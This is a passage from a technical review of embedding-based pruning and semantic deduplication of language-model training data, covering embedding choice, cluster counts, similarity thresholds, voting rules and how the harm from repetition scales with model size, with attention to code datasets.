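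The standard embeddings came from a CLIP model trained on LAION-440M, while OpenAI's model was trained on a private collection of 400 million captioned images. An embedding model therefore doesn't need to have been trained on a dataset to prune it. But both models were trained to match images with captions, on similar amounts of data, so they probably place the same images close together. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a different kind of embedding model.

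Tirumala and colleagues tried more varied models on web text. Their usual embedding is OPT-125M's vector at a document's last token, and they noticed it tended to group documents by how they end. For example, unrelated encyclopedia articles might land in one cluster if they all ended with the same email address. This bias probably helps D4 find templates, which tend to end alike. In code, it could group unrelated Python scripts that end with the same few lines for starting the program.

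As alternatives to OPT embeddings, the team tested two SentenceTransformer models, which were trained on more than a billion pairs of similar texts and read only the first few hundred tokens of a document. The team selected data with D4 in each embedding space and trained language models on the results. Models with 8 million, 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters did better on data chosen with the SentenceTransformers. At 6.7 billion parameters, OPT embeddings beat the only SentenceTransformer that the team had the budget to test.

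The team inspected the clusters and found that D4 had deleted a disproportionate number of long documents when it used the SentenceTransformers. It suspects that text long enough to fill the input window is unusual for a model trained on sentence pairs, so the model places long documents close together whatever they contain. The problem persisted when the team averaged the vectors of 256-token pieces and when it switched to Contriever, a model trained to recognise whether two passages come from the same document. The loss of long documents may explain the reversal if larger models learn more from them than small ones do, but the team didn't test that. The reversal is also based on single training runs.

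Singh and colleagues found that StarEncoder has its own length problem, so the choice of embedding model could matter for code too. Small trial runs may not show which one to use, because the best embedding model for training a 1.3-billion-parameter model may not be the best for a larger one.

### Embeddings compared with losses and gradients

Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, asked whether it matters more how a method represents the data or how it selects from them. They compared three representations of a training example:

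- the hidden state, which is an ordinary embedding taken from a model's last layer
- training dynamics, such as the model's loss on the example at successive points in training
- the gradient, the direction in which training on the example would push the model's parameters

They combined each representation with three selection algorithms: prototype pruning, even sampling from clusters, and LESS, which favours examples that resemble a validation set. Each combination picked 30% of the data, so two random picks would share 30% of their examples on average. On a dataset for detecting hate speech, prototype pruning using gradients shared 79% of its picks with LESS using gradients, but only 26% with prototype pruning using hidden states. Changing the representation therefore altered the selection far more than changing the algorithm did.

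A small classifier shows why the representations can disagree. It has a weight vector w, and each example has a hidden state h and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The margin is z = y(w · h), as in the perceptron. With the standard loss for such classifiers, the gradient for w is

$$g = -\frac{y\,h}{1+e^{z}}.$$

The fraction 1/(1 + e^z) is the probability the classifier gives the wrong answer. Suppose w = (1, 0) and all labels are +1. Two examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1) lie on the boundary between the classes, where z = 0, and their gradients are 1 apart. Two others at (4, 1) and (4, −1) have z = 4, and their gradients are only 0.036 apart. The hidden states are 2 apart in both pairs, so an embedding method would treat the pairs as equally varied, although the classifier has almost nothing left to learn from the pair far from the boundary.

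This also casts doubt on using distance from a centroid to measure difficulty, which Sorscher and colleagues had supported only with experiments on images. Du and colleagues generated 600 artificial points in two classes and applied prototype pruning to the points' hidden states. Prototype pruning is meant to keep hard examples, but most of the points it kept were easy ones, far from the class boundary and already classified correctly.

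The team then fine-tuned small language models to detect hate speech, work out what a pronoun refers to, and summarise dialogues. Methods based on hidden states did no better than random selection on any of the three tasks, and did particularly badly when they kept little data. Taking the hidden states from a model already fine-tuned on the task made little difference. Gradients worked better on most tasks, but processing them can take more than ten times as long as training, which makes them impractical for a large code collection.

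These findings are compatible with the SemDeDup result. Abbas and colleagues replaced one embedding model with a closely related one, while Du and colleagues replaced embeddings with losses and gradients. For SemDeDup to select similar data with two embedding models, the models also only need to identify the same near-duplicates, which is easy in a collection where 30% of the images have a practically identical partner. For prototype pruning, they need to produce a similar layout of the whole dataset. Different selections can also produce similar scores. Two random halves of a large dataset, drawn independently, share only about half their documents, yet models trained on them usually perform about equally well.

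Du and colleagues point out that earlier work with hidden states kept most of the data or started from noisy pretraining collections. For code, the choice of embedding model therefore probably matters least when a developer removes near-copies from raw files, and most when they select a small share of a clean instruction dataset.

### Number of clusters

In the image tests, accuracy rose slightly with the number of clusters, from 66.56% at 10,000 to 67.11% at 70,000. This is probably chance, because using fewer clusters puts fewer duplicates in different clusters and should help SemDeDup if anything. Accuracy was highest with 10,000 clusters when the right category only had to be among the model's top five guesses. For prototype pruning, Tirumala and colleagues tried several cluster counts on C4 with 125-million-parameter models and found no significant effect on perplexity.

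Small-cluster pruning may be much more sensitive to the number of clusters than SemDeDup or prototype pruning. In SemDeDup, the number of clusters affects which duplicate pairs the method misses, and in prototype pruning it shifts the centroids the method measures distance from. Small-cluster pruning scores each file by the size of its cluster, so all files tie when there is only one cluster or as many clusters as files. In between, the ranking depends on how finely k-means happens to divide each kind of file.

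Suppose a collection has 900 similar generated scripts, 60 web scrapers and 40 programs that read seismic data, and the rule may delete 100 files. With k = 3, the clusters could match the three groups, and the rule would delete every scraper and seismic program. With k = 20, k-means might split the generated scripts into 18 clusters of 50. The rule would then delete the 40 seismic programs and 60 generated scripts, and keep all the scrapers.

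Far-from-centroid pruning has a similar weakness. It removes the seismic programs as outliers if k is too small for them to get their own centroid, but keeps them if they do get one, because they then lie close to it.

Yang and colleagues used k = 100 for 12.6 million Python files. The rule of thumb that Tirumala and colleagues cite, the square root of the number of documents, would give about 3,500. At k = 100, small-cluster pruning typically deletes tens of thousands of files at a time, so moving a few cluster boundaries can change the dataset considerably. K-means also starts from random centres, so a second run may produce different small clusters. Developers could check this without training a model by clustering the files several times, with different values of k and different random starts, and counting how many of the same files pruning deletes each time.

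### What a threshold means

Abbas and colleagues chose SemDeDup's threshold ε, a cosine distance, to reach a target dataset size. On LAION-440M, an ε of 0.03 left 72.1% of the images, 0.07 left 63.4%, 0.124 left 49.9% and 0.26 left 19.8%. The relationship is close to linear, so interpolation works well, and an ε of about 0.104 would keep 55%. C4 needed different thresholds for the same percentages, so an ε copied from one project to another can delete a very different share of the data.

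The same similarity score can also mean different things in different embedding models. Meituan's *CuraWeb* compared four models using GPT-4o's judgments of web pages. More than 40% of jina-v3's high-similarity pairs were false matches, because the model gave too much weight to the beginnings of documents. With such a model, source files that open with the same licence notice could be mistaken for duplicates. Two sizes of Qwen3 also separated true matches from false ones less well than EmbeddingGemma-300m, which *CuraWeb* chose.

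The team's voting rule deletes a document only if its close matches add up to more than 10 points. The team designed it this way partly to protect technical pages, which share so much vocabulary that a single close match is weak evidence of duplication. A page with one match at 0.995 gets 8 points and is kept, while a page with matches at 0.985 and 0.945 gets 7 + 4 = 11 and is deleted. At similarities just above 0.90, a page needs six matches to be deleted.

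| Similarity | Points per match | False matches with a single match | False matches with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Voting cuts the error rate by about a quarter in the highest band and by about half in the lowest. If errors were independent, requiring two matches in the highest band would lower the rate from 37.5% to about 14% (0.375²). The measured rate is 28%, which suggests that false matches tend to occur together, as expected among pages that share a template or specialised vocabulary.

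The rule may also protect technical pages less than the team intended. Pages on science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 25.1% of the 7.97 billion documents before semantic deduplication and 19.5% of the 6.42 billion after it. If those shares hold for the whole corpus, deduplication deleted about 37% of these pages but only 13% of the others. The number of pages about code fell by about 25%. Some of these deletions may be justified, since tables and online calculators are repetitive. The team didn't train a comparison model on data pruned with a fixed threshold, so *CuraWeb* doesn't show whether voting produces a better model.

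Which copy was kept barely mattered for images, but it could matter more for code, where a group may contain old and current versions of the same file.

### Larger models find more duplicates

The right threshold may also depend on the model being trained. Kazdan and colleagues define two documents as effective duplicates if their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and whether they do can vary between models.

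The experiment with translated and garbled web texts also measured how reliably gradient similarity distinguishes an altered copy of a text from an unrelated text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Early in training, the scores were near 0.5 because superficial features such as language or capital letters dominated the gradients. The scores rose during training, and larger models reached a given score in fewer steps. A large code model might likewise learn much the same thing from two versions of a function with different variable names, while a small one learns something different from each, but the experiment used only web text.

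Larger corpora also contain more close neighbours. If N documents were spread evenly over a d-dimensional embedding space, the average distance to the nearest neighbour would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d). With 768 dimensions, going from ten thousand documents to 100 million would shrink it by only about 2%. Real documents are far from evenly spread. In the team's web corpus, above ten million documents, the distances began to fall much faster than a curve of this form. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the faster fall began at about a tenth of that size.

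The pruning comparison used 12.6 million Python files, which is close to the size at which the web curve bends. The Stack v2 has more than 40 million, well past that size. Generated files such as Django migrations could make the curve for code bend earlier, as machine-written text did, but that is a guess.

Kazdan and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how many distinct documents a training set is effectively drawn from. It starts with the average similarity M between each document in a sample of N and its nearest neighbour. Let m₀ be the average expected without duplicates, and m₊ the typical similarity of a duplicate pair. The share of documents with a duplicate in the sample, q, and the effective number of distinct documents, K, are then roughly

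$$q = \frac{M - m_0}{m_+ - m_0}, \qquad K = \frac{N-1}{-\ln(1-q)}.$$

For a sample of one million with m₀ = 0.70, m₊ = 1 and M = 0.76, q is 0.2 and K is about 4.5 million. A developer would have to calibrate m₀ and m₊ for code, for instance with a sample known to have few duplicates and pairs of files known to do the same thing.

To see how a small K affects training, the team trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but increasingly hurt larger ones. A formula based on training compute and pool size predicted the models' losses with an average error of 0.77%. Using the estimate of K instead of the true pool size raised the error only to 0.90%. The team regards these exact repeats as a worst case for documents that merely share a meaning.

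### Repetition and the size of the test models

The experiments of Chudnovsky and colleagues, who repeated a tenth of the training tokens, also show more damage in larger models. At the worst number of repeats, the waste was equivalent to 19% of the compute for a model with 34 million parameters, 26% for one with 153 million and 33% for one with 344 million. The worst number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. Training for longer or shorter hardly changed it. The team fitted the trend as

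$$R_{\text{worst}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96},$$

where N is now the number of parameters. Extended to the sizes in the code experiments, this gives about 36 repeats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 8 for one with 7 billion. A file with nine near-identical versions, each read in four passes, would reach 36 exposures. Two versions read in four passes would reach 8. Ordinary levels of duplication in a code collection could therefore be close to the most harmful level for models of this size.

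This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model behind the formula is about a fifth the size of the smaller code model. At 62 billion parameters the formula gives a worst case of a single repeat, so it must fail somewhere below that size. The code models had also already trained on other text, and they repeated their whole dataset rather than a tenth of it.

If larger models lose more to duplicates, SemDeDup's low HumanEval score at 1.5 billion parameters doesn't show that it would do badly for a much larger model. But if SemDeDup deleted files that only looked like duplicates, as it may have done with short files, a larger model could lose just as much from the deletion. There is no comparable evidence on whether small clusters and outliers become more or less useful as models grow. Singh and colleagues tested the combined SCIP rule at 7 billion parameters, but they also changed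 the length of training and the amount of data, so their results can't isolate the effect of model size.
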